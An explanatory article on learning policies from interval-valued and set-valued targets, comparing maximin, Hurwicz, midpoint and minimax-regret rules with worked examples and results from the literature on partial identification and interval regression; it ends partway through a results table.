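# Learning policies from interval-valued or set-valued targets: worst-case, midpoint and regret objectives, and the risk of paralysis

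## What are interval-valued, set-valued and sign-ambiguous targets?

Machine-learning systems usually learn from exact targets, such as a recorded price in regression or a numerical reward in reinforcement learning, but often the exact value is unknown. An interval-valued target gives the learner only a lower bound L and an upper bound U. A set-valued target is a set of candidate values, reward functions or models, any of which may be the true one. A target is sign-ambiguous when its interval, its set, or a probability distribution over its values includes both gains and losses relative to a default action, such as doing nothing or keeping the status quo.

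Most of the difficulty comes from sign-ambiguous targets, where an action's possible values lie on both sides of the default. The choice then depends on how the learner treats its uncertainty. Any sensible rule selects an action whose possible values all lie above the default and rejects one whose possible values all lie below it.

### Policies, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learners that act repeatedly and receive feedback. A policy is a rule that maps the learner's situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward is the number the learner receives after acting. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual model of the environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, expected rewards, and probabilities of moving to each next state that depend only on the current state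 and action.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fall. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. A critic is a learned estimate of such a function, and many algorithms use one to train the policy. With only one state and one step, an action's value is its expected reward, and the problem of uncertain targets already arises in this case.

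### Three kinds of target

*Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) defines interval data as triples (x, l, u), where x is an input and the true label lies between the bounds l and u. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case l = u. The bounds don't show how likely each value in the interval is, so we can't assume from them that the middle is more probable than the ends, or that all values are equally probable.

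The weights in a probability distribution must sum to one, which makes ignorance hard to express, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Adding a candidate to a set leaves the other candidates as possible as before, whereas raising the probability of one value lowers the probability of others. The usual way to represent ignorance is a uniform distribution, and they use the size of a cube to show why it fails. Suppose the side measures between 1 and 2 centimetres. A uniform distribution over the side gives a 50% chance that the volume is below 3.375 cubic centimetres. A uniform distribution over the volume, which runs from 1 to 8, gives about 34% for the same event. The intervals [1, 2] for the side and [1, 8] for the volume don't conflict, since each follows from the other.

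A set can also record how several unknowns are related, which separate intervals cannot do. Suppose a business has two forecasts. In the good one, a new plan earns 3 and the old plan earns 2. In the bad one, the new plan earns 0 and the old plan loses 1. The new plan is better by 1 under both forecasts. But the intervals alone, [0, 3] for the new plan and [−1, 2] for the old, also allow a case in neither forecast, where the new plan earns 0 and the old plan earns 2.

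These kinds of target can also combine. When each candidate model is probabilistic, the natural target is a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set in the literature on imprecise probability.

### Gains, losses and the default action

The running example is a choice between a default worth exactly 0 and an action worth somewhere in [−2, 6], with nothing else known. These bounds allow the action's average value to be −1.2, if −2 has probability 0.9 and 6 has probability 0.1, or 5.2, if those probabilities are reversed.

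The minus sign in [−2, 6] has meaning only relative to the default, which is worth 0. If we add 10 to every value, the default is worth 10 and the action between 8 and 16, so every number is positive but the decision is the same. The decision depends on the difference between the action and the default. When both are uncertain, this difference must be calculated separately for each candidate. In the business example, the difference is +1 under each forecast, but subtracting the two intervals gives [−2, 4]. The sign becomes ambiguous only because subtracting the intervals ignores which values belong to the same forecast.

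Someone also has to choose which option is the default, and that choice can bias the decision. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the example of clinical trials, where by convention the existing treatment stays in use unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. Researchers usually hold the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis to 5% but accept a 10–20% chance of missing a real difference. Manski objects that the theory of hypothesis testing does not justify this asymmetry. In the running example, swapping the two options turns [−2, 6] into [−6, 2].

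### Where the bounds come from

Sometimes a person supplies the interval. A trader may be unwilling to name one price for a bond that rarely trades, but willing to put it between 94 and 101. Pukdee and colleagues note that for many tasks human labellers find it easier to give an interval than a precise value, and they mention bond pricing as a field where intervals are readily available for unlabelled data.

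Targets can also be set-valued because models disagree. Several dozen groups run climate models that share the same basic physics but approximate it differently, and Manski reports that the historical record has not been enough to identify a best one. The common practice is to merge their outputs into a single projection. For squared error and other convex losses, it follows from algebra that the averaged prediction is at least as accurate as the models are on average, whatever they predict, yet climate scientists cite this as a finding in favour of merging. Manski instead proposes keeping every credible model as a candidate, which yields a set-valued target. Reward models are networks trained to score a language model's responses, and the same situation arises when several of them give one response different scores.

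Small samples produce intervals too. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The exact 95% confidence interval for its probability of heads runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. For a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, the interval for the expected value then runs from −0.30 to 0.87, which makes it a sign-ambiguous target if the default is not to bet. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval for the bet narrows to between 0.34 and 0.46, so the sign is no longer ambiguous. The true value can still fall outside such intervals, because the procedure misses it in up to 5% of samples. They are also valid only if the same coin is used throughout, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark.

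More tosses do not always help. Economists speak of partial identification when the data and the assumptions confine a quantity to a set and even an unlimited sample would not shrink that set to a point. Missing data give the simplest case. Let y be an outcome between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of the population whose outcome the researcher can observe. The population average is a weighted sum of two averages:

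E[y] = p × (average of observed outcomes) + (1 − p) × (average of missing outcomes)

A large sample reveals p and the average of the observed outcomes, which we can call m. It reveals nothing about the average of the missing outcomes, except that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in 0 and then 1 gives

pm ≤ E[y] ≤ pm + (1 − p).

The interval's width is 1 − p, the share of outcomes that are missing. If 80% of outcomes are observable and average 0.6, the population average lies between 0.48 and 0.68. Collecting ten times as many records would not narrow this interval, because the same share of outcomes would still be missing.

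The same reasoning applies to actions a person did not take, since the outcomes of those actions are always missing. Suppose 30% of the people in a dataset took a new action, with an average outcome of 0.6, and 70% took the default, with an average of 0.5. If everyone took the new action, the average would lie between 0.18 and 0.88. If everyone took the default, it would lie between 0.35 and 0.65. The advantage of the new action is therefore between −0.47 and 0.53.

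That range includes zero, as it always will with two actions, outcomes between 0 and 1, and no further assumptions. If every unseen outcome is 0 for the new action and 1 for the default, the default does at least as well for every person. Swapping these values favours the new action. The interval for the difference always has width 1, and recorded decisions alone can never show which action is better on average.

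Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the missing outcomes have the same average as the observed ones, it shrinks to a point. That assumption is believable when actions are randomly assigned, but often not otherwise. Manski also describes weaker assumptions. In one example, the records of three clinicians bound a survival probability by [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the true probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in the overlap, [0.5, 0.6], which is determined by the two wider intervals alone.

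### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An interval can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself and cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the word's meaning.

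On the epistemic reading, the action worth somewhere in [−2, 6] has one fixed value that nobody knows. Every repetition brings the same gain or the same loss, though a single trial might reveal which. On an aleatoric reading, each trial yields either −2 or 6 at known odds. The learner gets no new information about the action's worth from a trial, and good and bad luck average out over many repetitions.

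The boundary depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so what looked like randomness would turn out to be ignorance. Likewise, two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely once a second is measured.

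"Reducible" also needs a qualification that is important for partial identification. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with a hidden fair bit and two regions of input. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. The learner must predict a label in the second region, where the label equals the bit. Data from the first region provide no information about the bit, however many there are, while one observation from the second removes all the uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. The interval from ten coin tosses reflects the first kind, and the missing-data bound reflects the second. In a noisy version where a small share η of the training data comes from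 the second region, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η, so a learner may need many samples to learn about actions it has rarely tried.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to measure than to define. A common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Young proves that under some training conditions this disagreement falls to zero although real uncertainty remains, and that under others it only reflects the networks' random starting weights. An interval derived from an ensemble can therefore be far too narrow or far too wide. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which estimators of each kind did about as well at the other kind's task, and concludes that no exact split is possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects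 to the vocabulary because researchers use two words for more than two concepts. The distinction is still useful for asking what information, if any, would narrow a particular interval.

### Why the learner needs a single number

Most current learners improve by gradient steps. In the policy-gradient methods that Murphy describes, the policy has adjustable parameters θ, its expected return is a single number J(θ), and the algorithm repeatedly moves θ in the direction that raises J fastest. With an interval-valued target, there is no single J to raise. Let θ be the probability of taking the action in the running example. The policy's expected return is θ times the action's unknown value, so it lies between −2θ and 6θ. The slope is −2 at the lower end of the interval, which moves the policy towards never acting, and 6 at the upper end, which moves it towards always acting.

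For prediction from interval targets, Pukdee and colleagues first consider a loss that is 0 for a prediction inside the interval and 1 for one outside it. This loss jumps at the bounds and is flat everywhere else, so gradient methods can't minimize it. Pukdee and colleagues therefore replace it with a loss that measures how far the prediction lies from the nearest point of the interval. This is enough to move predictions into the interval, but every prediction inside it still has the same loss. The new loss therefore doesn't help a learner choose between an option worth 0 and one worth somewhere in [−2, 6], because the better choice depends on where in the interval the value lies.

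The obstacle also arises without gradients. Manski points out that maximising welfare is logically impossible when one action is better in one possible state of the world, another is better in a second, and nobody knows which state is true. The designer has to add a decision rule. The rule may turn each interval into a number, such as its worst value or its midpoint, or it may rank the options against one another, for instance by how much each could fall short of the best alternative.

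## What does each decision rule choose when the interval contains zero?

Five decision rules cover most of the choices a designer might make. The maximin rule scores an option by its worst possible value, the maximax rule by its best, and the Hurwicz rule by a weighted average of the two. The midpoint rule weights the best and worst values equally. The minimax regret rule compares each option with its alternatives.

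Let v(a, s) be the value of option a when s is the true state, where s can be any state the learner considers possible. The rules select as follows:

- Maximin: the option with the highest min_s v(a, s).
- Maximax: the option with the highest max_s v(a, s).
- Hurwicz: the option with the highest α max_s v(a, s) + (1 − α) min_s v(a, s), for a fixed α between 0 and 1.
- Midpoint: the same with α = 1/2, which for an interval is (L + U)/2.
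- Minimax regret: the option with the lowest max_s [max_b v(b, s) − v(a, s)], where b runs over all available options.

Sinn (1980) credits the maximin rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, the weighted average to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, and minimax regret to Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Leonard Savage in 1951. None of these rules requires probabilities.

In the running example, the default is worth 0 and the action somewhere in [−2, 6].

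| Rule | Action compared with default | Choice | Acts on [L, U], with a default of 0, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −2 against 0 | default | L > 0 |
| Maximax | 6 against 0 | action | U > 0 |
| Hurwicz | 8α − 2 against 0 | action if α > 0.25 | αU + (1 − α)L > 0 |
| Midpoint | 2 against 0 | action | L + U > 0 |
| Minimax regret | largest regret 2 against 6 | action | L + U > 0 |

A learner that keeps the default has a regret of 6 if the action was worth 6, while one that acts has a regret of 2 if the action was worth −2.

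A learner that may randomise can do better still by this measure. Suppose it acts with probability p. Its expected regret is 2p if the action is worth −2 and 6(1 − p) if the action is worth 6. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.75. The largest expected regret is then 1.5. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, derives the general solution for an interval that contains zero:

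p = U/(U − L), with largest expected regret −LU/(U − L).

Randomising lowers the largest regret by a quarter in the running example, to 1.5, and by half when the interval is symmetric around zero. But 1.5 is an average over the random draw. The learner still keeps the default one time in four, and may then miss the full gain of 6.

When the interval contains zero, a designer can call a choice reasonable under some criterion but not optimal, as Manski puts it, so each rule has to be justified by the reasons for using it.

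### The case for maximin

The simplest reason to use the worst-case rule is that it guarantees the learner at least the score of the option it chose, whatever the true state. Wald considered this approach reasonable when the states have no probability distribution or the experimenter doesn't know it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) give a deeper argument in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People are typically indifferent between black and red within each urn, yet prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B fits this pattern, because indifference between its colours implies 50%, which would make the urns equally attractive. A set of probabilities can fit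 it if people judge each bet by its lowest expected winnings. For example, someone who does this and thinks the chance of black in urn B is anywhere from 40% to 60% values either bet on urn B at $40 and either bet on urn A at $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler then ask which preferences lead to this behaviour in general. Four of their axioms are routine: a person can rank all options consistently, small changes in the odds don't cause jumps in the ranking, an option that is at least as good in every state doesn't rank lower, and the person isn't indifferent between everything. The other two concern hedging. If someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red in urn B, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. Under the standard independence axiom of expected utility theory, a person who is indifferent between the two bets must also be indifferent between either bet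 and this mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken that axiom to certainty-independence, which requires a preference between two options to hold when both are mixed in the same proportion with a prize that is the same in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

They prove that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks options by

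min over P in C of the expected utility under P.

The theorem does not determine how large C should be. A set with only one distribution satisfies every axiom and gives ordinary expected utility. Suppose, in the running example, that the action is worth either −2 or 6, and every distribution in C gives 6 a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The lowest expected value is then 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4, so even a learner that maximizes the lowest expected value acts. The worst-case score is −2 only when C includes a distribution that makes −2 certain. The axioms support taking a minimum over some set, but a designer needs a separate argument for using the widest set.

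The main objection is that maximin ignores everything above the worst value. The rule still selects the default if the interval changes from [−2, 6] to [−0.01, 6,000,000]. That would be sensible if an opponent picked the state to hurt the learner, but here the state is simply an unknown fact about the world. In some statistical problems, maximin even selects the same action whatever the data show.

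### Optimism and the Hurwicz weight

Maximax, the opposite extreme, chooses [−1,000, 1] over a certain 0, so few readers will want it as a general policy. Hurwicz proposed his weighted average in 1951 for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. The weight α measures optimism, with maximin at α = 0 and maximax at α = 1.

Hurwicz also argued for looking only at the extremes, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified version of his proof. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and respect dominance, meaning that an option better in every state ranks higher and one at least as good in every state doesn't rank lower. Moving the same payoffs to different states must make no difference, since an ignorant learner has no reason to think one state more likely than another. Splitting one state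 into two must also make no difference, as long as each option has the same payoff in both halves.

Suppose two options have payoffs (−2, −2, 6) and (6, 6, −2) across three states. Neither option distinguishes the first two states, so we can merge them and write the options as (−2, 6) and (6, −2). These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the learner must be indifferent. We can also reorder (6, 6, −2) as (−2, 6, 6). The learner is therefore indifferent between (−2, −2, 6), (−2, 6, 6) and, by dominance, (−2, x, 6) for every x between −2 and 6, so only the best and worst payoffs matter.

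This conclusion is hard to accept, because (−2, 6, 6) is never worse than (−2, −2, 6) and is better by 8 in one state. If we add the condition that such an option must rank higher, the conditions contradict one another. The problem is more serious for set-valued targets than for a bare interval, which gives no information about the values between its endpoints. If nine reward models score a response 6 and a tenth scores it −2, the Hurwicz score is the same as if nine had scored it −2 and one had scored it 6. With a default worth 0, all five rules treat the two cases the same.

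The other objection is that the data do not determine α, but a rough value is often enough. In the running example, someone who wants to act needs to defend only α > 0.25.

### Equal weights and the midpoint

The usual argument for the midpoint is that ignorance gives no reason to favour either end. Sinn notes that in Savage's later theory a decision maker assigns subjective probabilities and maximises expected utility, but the theory doesn't specify which probabilities to assign. He argues that under complete ignorance each of n states should get probability 1/n. With the two states −2 and 6, this gives an expected value of 2. Any distribution symmetric around the middle of the interval gives the same expected value.

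The cube from the previous section shows the weakness of this argument. Suppose the cube's side is in [1, 2], the cube is worth its volume, and someone offers 4 for it. The midpoint of the side is 1.5, which gives a volume of 3.375, so the owner should sell. But the volume is in [1, 8], with a midpoint of 4.5, so the owner should keep it. The owner can resolve this conflict by taking the midpoint of the quantity they want to maximise, which here is the volume. It is less clear what to do with a reward score whose scale is arbitrary, because stretching the upper part of the scale moves every midpoint. Maximin and maximax avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the values.

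The midpoint rule also ignores the interval's width. The intervals [−2, 6] and [−998, 1,002] both have a midpoint of 2, so the rule accepts either one, even though the possible loss is 2 in the first and 998 in the second. A designer who cares about large losses has to give them extra weight in the values themselves or choose another rule.

### Why minimise regret?

The minimax regret choice doesn't depend on payoffs the learner can't affect, but the maximin choice can. Suppose option a is worth 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while option b is worth 1 in both. Maximin selects b. If every option earns 5 more in state 1, a is worth 5 and 4, b is worth 6 and 1, and maximin switches to a. The largest regrets are 1 for a and 3 for b with or without the bonus, so minimax regret selects a in both cases.

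Manski favours the rule because regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the true state. When a choice between two treatments depends on sample data, the expected regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss from that mistake. Expected regret therefore weighs errors in both directions by the loss they cause, unlike the conventional hypothesis test. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the econometrics of policy choice, describes regret as the field's usual measure of loss and the worst case as its usual way of handling unknown states. Opocher interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker could have to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

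Minimax regret is still a worst-case rule, and Opocher reports a common complaint that the states which determine the worst case are often implausible. In the running example, an upper bound of 600 that is too high would make the default look terrible, just as a lower bound that is too low makes the action look terrible under maximin. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff also objected that nobody had shown that getting 3 instead of 5 is as regrettable as getting 9 instead of 11.

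### Splitting a population between two treatments

A planner who treats many people has an alternative to randomising a single choice. Manski considers two treatments, A and B, with average outcomes in [L_A, U_A] and [L_B, U_B], where either could be better. If the planner can divide the population, minimax regret assigns treatment B to the fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

If A is the default worth 0 and B is the new treatment with a value in [−2, 6], the fraction who get B is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, the same as the probability above. Out of 1,000 patients, 750 get B. If B is worth −2 per patient, the total loss is 1,500, compared with 2,000 if everyone had received it. If B is worth 6, the 250 patients who go without it miss 1,500, compared with 6,000 if nobody had received it. The planner is certain to make some mistakes but limits the loss from either kind, which is why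 Manski compares the policy to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Maximin, in this setting, gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound.

The regret calculation leaves out a drawback of diversification. As Cui notes of randomised rules, people with identical characteristics can receive different recommendations, and some patients will find that unfair.

The formula also assumes that the planner knows the bounds, but in practice the planner must estimate them. In *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) study a planner whose data come from a trial with participants who differ from the people to be treated. The effect in the target population lies within a known distance k of the effect in the trial, which the planner estimates with standard error σ. Earlier work had found that minimising the largest expected regret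 divides the population only when k is large enough relative to σ, and otherwise gives everyone the same treatment. Kitagawa and colleagues square the regret before averaging over samples, which penalises rules that usually do well but occasionally do very badly.

With squared regret, the best rule always divides the population. If t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the fraction that receives the new treatment is

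e^(2a*t) / (e^(2a*t) + 1),

where a* is about 1.23 when k = 0 and smaller otherwise. An estimate one standard error above zero leads to treating about 92% of people when k = 0. The fraction moves towards one half as k grows.

### When regret and the midpoint agree

In the table, the midpoint rule and deterministic minimax regret act under the same condition, L + U > 0. Cui shows that the match holds for any two actions whose bounds are independent, meaning that either action can take its best value while the other takes its worst. The derivation is short. Choosing a is most regrettable when a has its lowest value and b its highest, which gives a regret of U_b − L_a. For b, the largest regret is U_a − L_b. Minimax regret therefore selects a when

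U_b − L_a < U_a − L_b,

and moving the terms around gives

L_b + U_b < L_a + U_a,

which says that a has the higher midpoint. If one of the regrets is zero or negative, one interval lies entirely above the other and both rules select it.

With three actions, the midpoint and minimax regret rules can select different actions. Let a lie in [0, 10] and b in [4, 5]. The midpoints are 5 and 4.5, and the largest regrets are 5 for a and 6 for b, so both rules select a. Now add an action c in [0, 9]. Its midpoint is 4.5, so the midpoint rule still selects a. But if a is worth 0, the learner could have missed as much as 9 from c, compared with at most 5 from b. The largest regrets are now 9 for a, 6 for b and 10 for c, so minimax regret selects b.

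Chernoff thought this dependence on an unchosen option was a very serious flaw. Adding c gave no information about a or b, and neither end of c's interval is better than the same end of a's. This could matter in practice for a learner whose list of options is partly accidental. For example, if a language model ranks whichever responses it happened to sample, one more poor response could reorder the others.

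Opocher's compensation story suggests a defence of the switch. A policymaker who must pay for every shortfall faces a larger bill for choosing a once c is available, because c might have been worth 9. The switch therefore makes sense if the designer answers for missed opportunities, but it is hard to justify if only the outcome of the chosen action matters.

The switch also depends on treating c as independent of a. Suppose c is a weaker version of a that always earns 90% as much. Its interval is still [0, 9], but it can never beat a. The largest regret of a then returns to 5 while that of b stays at 6, so the rule chooses a again. A set-valued target that includes this link between a and c would prevent the switch.

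Another possible remedy is to compare options two at a time, so that c can't affect the choice between a and b. This gives the midpoint rule for independent intervals, but it can fail to give an answer for a set of candidate models. Suppose that under three models A is worth 0, 1 and 3, B is worth 3, 0 and 1, and C is worth 1, 3 and 0. Between A and B, the largest regrets are 3 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. By the same calculation, C beats B and A beats C.

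### Bounds on values and bounds on differences

The default in the running example is worth exactly 0, so bounds on the action's value are also bounds on its advantage over the default. When both options are uncertain, the two kinds of bounds can lead to different choices. Cui gives the example of a slot machine with two arms that both always pay something. A player who sees only the range of the difference between the payoffs might prefer one arm, then switch to the other after seeing each arm's own range.

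Suppose the left arm pays between 4 and 7 and the right arm between 1 and 8. A maximax player pulls the right arm because it can pay 8 and the left at most 7, even though the right arm's advantage lies in [−6, 4], which seems to favour the left. A Hurwicz player with α above 0.75 also pulls the right arm.

A worst-case rule can apply to the value of each arm or to the advantage of one arm over the other, and the two versions can choose differently. Suppose the right arm is the default. Maximin selects the left arm because its lowest payoff is 4, compared with 1 for the right arm. But the left arm's advantage over the right lies in [−4, 6], so a player who looks at the worst case of that advantage stays with the right arm. The same player would have stayed with the left arm if that had been the default. Cui lists this second version as a separate criterion, under which the standard of care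 changes only when the lower bound on the new treatment's advantage is above zero. Cui also remarks that most applied researchers follow it while they wait for more conclusive studies. A designer who describes a system as "worst-case" should therefore specify which version is meant, because only the second keeps the default whenever the interval for the advantage contains zero.

When the bounds are independent, the midpoint rule gives the same answer from the two arms' separate intervals as from the interval for their difference. The arms' midpoints are 5.5 and 4.5, and their difference is 1, which is also the midpoint of [−4, 6]. When the values are related, the two answers can differ. Suppose three forecasts value option a at 10, 3 and 4 and option b at 9, 6 and 3. The separate intervals are [3, 10] and [3, 9], so a has the higher midpoint. But the differences between a and b are 1, −3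 and 1, so the interval for the difference is [−3, 1], and its midpoint of −1 favors b. Minimax regret also selects b, because the largest regret is 3 for a and 1 for b.

### When bounds for each subgroup mislead

Choosing each person's treatment from an interval calculated for their group can do worse than using one interval for everyone. Cui constructs a case with two groups of equal size, where the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 in both. An analyst who doesn't know this worries that some hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and how well they do. The analyst therefore bounds the treatment's effect using an instrumental variable, which changes who takes the treatment but has no other effect on the outcome.

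Cui's probabilities give intervals of about [−0.293, 0.307] for the first group, [−0.302, 0.298] for the second, and [−0.298, 0.302] for the whole population. Deterministic minimax regret treats the first group, whose midpoint is positive, but not the second, whose midpoint is just below zero. The same rule correctly treats everyone when applied to the whole population. An ordinary regression also makes the correct choice for both groups, because this model contains no hidden factor.

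The case doesn't show that coarser intervals are generally safer. All three intervals are almost symmetric around zero, so very small differences determine the choice. If the second group made up 80% of the population instead of half, the population interval would also have a negative midpoint. The rule would then treat nobody, whereas applying it to the separate intervals would still treat the first group.

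Cui more modestly suggests starting with an ordinary estimate and using the bounds to check it. One example uses data on 3,010 men to estimate who would earn more by continuing their education beyond high school, with the presence of a nearby four-year college as the instrument. Based on the ordinary estimate, Cui recommended more education for 2,106 men and against it for the other 904. Cui then changed a recommendation only where the bounds excluded zero and supported the opposite choice. This changed the recommendations for 53 men, 45 in favor of more education and 8 against it.

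## When are the worst-case answer and the midpoint the same?

The decision rules in the previous section choose between options whose intervals the learner already has. Many learners instead train a model to predict a number for each option, then select the option with the highest prediction. Which number is conservative depends on the task. When a learner maximises a reward, the only risk is that the reward is low, so the conservative score for the action whose reward lies in [−2, 6] is −2. When a learner predicts a label in that interval, errors in both directions count, so the conservative prediction is the midpoint, 2. It can't be off by more than 4, while a prediction of −2 is off by 8 if the true value is 6.

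### The projection loss and the worst-case loss

Pukdee and colleagues study two ways to score a prediction z against an interval [L, U]. Their projection loss is the one described earlier, which measures the error against the nearest value in the interval. Their worst-case loss measures it against the farthest value. If ℓ(z, y) is the ordinary loss for predicting z when the label is y, then

projection loss = min over y in [L, U] of ℓ(z, y)

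worst-case loss = max over y in [L, U] of ℓ(z, y).

With absolute error and the interval [−2, 6], a prediction of 1 has a projection loss of 0 and a worst-case loss of 5. For a prediction of 7, the losses are 1 and 9. Both losses take little computation because the farthest value in the interval is always an endpoint, and so is the nearest value when the prediction lies outside the interval.

Both objectives are older than this work. Wiencierz and Cattaneo (2015), in *On the Validity of Minimin and Minimax Methods for Support Vector Regression*, analyse them for a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. They credit the proposal to Utkin and Coolen in 2011, and prove that each objective has exactly one best function when it includes a penalty on complicated functions.

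### Why worst-case absolute error leads to the midpoint

Let c be the midpoint and h = (U − L)/2 half the width. The distances from a prediction z to the two ends, for z inside the interval, are

z − L = h + (z − c) and U − z = h − (z − c).

The larger of these is h + |z − c|, and the same formula holds outside the interval. So

worst-case absolute error = |z − c| + h.

Because h depends only on the data, minimising the total worst-case absolute error over a dataset is the same as regression with the midpoints as labels and absolute error as the loss. Practitioners often use midpoints for convenience, and this result from Pukdee and colleagues justifies this without assuming that every value in the interval is equally likely.

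### Squared error gives wide intervals more weight

For squared error, the worst case is

(|z − c| + h)² = (z − c)² + 2h|z − c| + h².

The best prediction for a single interval is still its midpoint. The same holds for a whole dataset if the model is flexible enough to fit every midpoint exactly. The worst-case and midpoint answers differ when the model cannot fit them all, because the middle term penalises distance from each midpoint in proportion to the interval's width.

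Suppose we must make the same prediction for both [3, 5] and [4, 12], whose midpoints are 4 and 8. Squared-error regression on the midpoints gives 6. Minimising the worst-case squared error gives 7.5, where the largest possible error is 4.5 for both intervals. If the second interval widens to [0, 16], its midpoint is still 8, but the best worst-case prediction moves to 8 and the narrow interval has no influence. Normal statistical practice does the reverse and gives less weight to less precise labels. Absolute error doesn't have this problem, though in this example it makes every prediction from 4 to 8 equally good.

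### When intervals can reveal the true function

The projection loss treats all predictions inside an interval as equally good, but many overlapping intervals can still determine the answer. In *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared a "selecting" method, which trains on one value from each interval, with a "limiting" method, which trains the model to keep its predictions inside the intervals. They showed that the limiting method is statistically consistent, meaning its predictions converge to the true values as the data grow.

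Pukdee and colleagues explain that this result depends on two assumptions. The first is realizability, which means that the model can represent the true function. The second is an ambiguity degree below 1, which means that for any input, every wrong value has some chance of falling outside the interval. Suppose a bond is worth 98 and traders give intervals of varying width and position. If each wrong price eventually falls outside someone's interval, only 98 remains. But if every trader reports [95, 101], asking more traders will never rule out a price of 99.

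Pukdee and colleagues replace the second assumption with a limit on how fast the function can change. If its value changes by at most k for each unit of distance between inputs, an interval at one input also restricts the values at nearby inputs. Suppose the value at one input lies in [−2, 6], the value at an input one unit away lies in [3, 5], and k = 1. The first value must then be at least 3 − 1 = 2 and at most 5 + 1 = 6, so its interval shrinks to [2, 6]. The target is no longer sign-ambiguous, and its midpoint has moved from 2 to 4. With k = 4, the second interval only raises the lower bound of the first to −1, and with k = 6 it doesn't narrow the first interval.

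They prove that, under realizability, the expected absolute error of a model trained on the projection loss is at most the average width of these reduced intervals, plus terms that vanish as the dataset grows. They then drop realizability too, which adds to the bound the error of the best function in the class and a further term that grows with that error. A smaller k makes the intervals narrower, but if k is too small, the model can't represent the true function and the intervals may exclude the true value.

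### Limiting the worst case to plausible functions

The worst-case loss lets an imaginary adversary pick any label from each interval separately. Some combinations of labels may not fit any function the designer considers plausible. Pukdee and colleagues therefore also consider an adversary who must choose a single function from the model's class that passes through every interval.

They construct an example in which limiting the adversary makes an arbitrarily large difference. The model must predict the same constant for two equally common inputs, and the true value for both is 0. If, for example, the intervals are [−100, 1] and [−1, 2], a constant that fits both must lie in [−1, 1], so the limited adversary leads to a prediction of 0, which is correct. The unlimited adversary leads to regression on the midpoints, −49.5 and 0.5. Under absolute error, every constant between these two is equally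 good, and the proof picks the middle of the range. But the failure doesn't depend on how the tie is broken. If the first input is even slightly more common than the second, the only best answer is −49.5, and with squared error and equally common inputs it is −49. Lowering the first interval's lower bound increases these errors without limit.

The limited adversary gets a perfect score partly because the example puts the true value at the centre of the overlap. If the true value were 0.9, the prediction would still be 0. But the error could never exceed 1, whatever the lower bound of the first interval.

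The limited worst case has no simple formula, so Pukdee and colleagues approximate it. In one version, they train several networks on the projection loss, treat each network's predictions as a plausible set of labels, and train a final network to minimise its loss against whichever set gives the largest loss. Another version minimises the average loss over the sets.

### What the experiments found

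Pukdee and colleagues tested these methods on five public datasets from the UCI repository, covering abalone, aerofoil noise, concrete strength, housing and a power plant. The datasets contain exact labels, so they replaced each training label with an interval and measured the error against the exact values. They chose each interval's width at random, from zero up to roughly the full range of the labels, and placed the true value at a random position inside it. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten runs.

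| Dataset | Projection loss | Worst case, any label (midpoint) | Worst case, plausible labels | Average, plausible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil | 2.46 | 2.65 | 3.31 | 2.42 |
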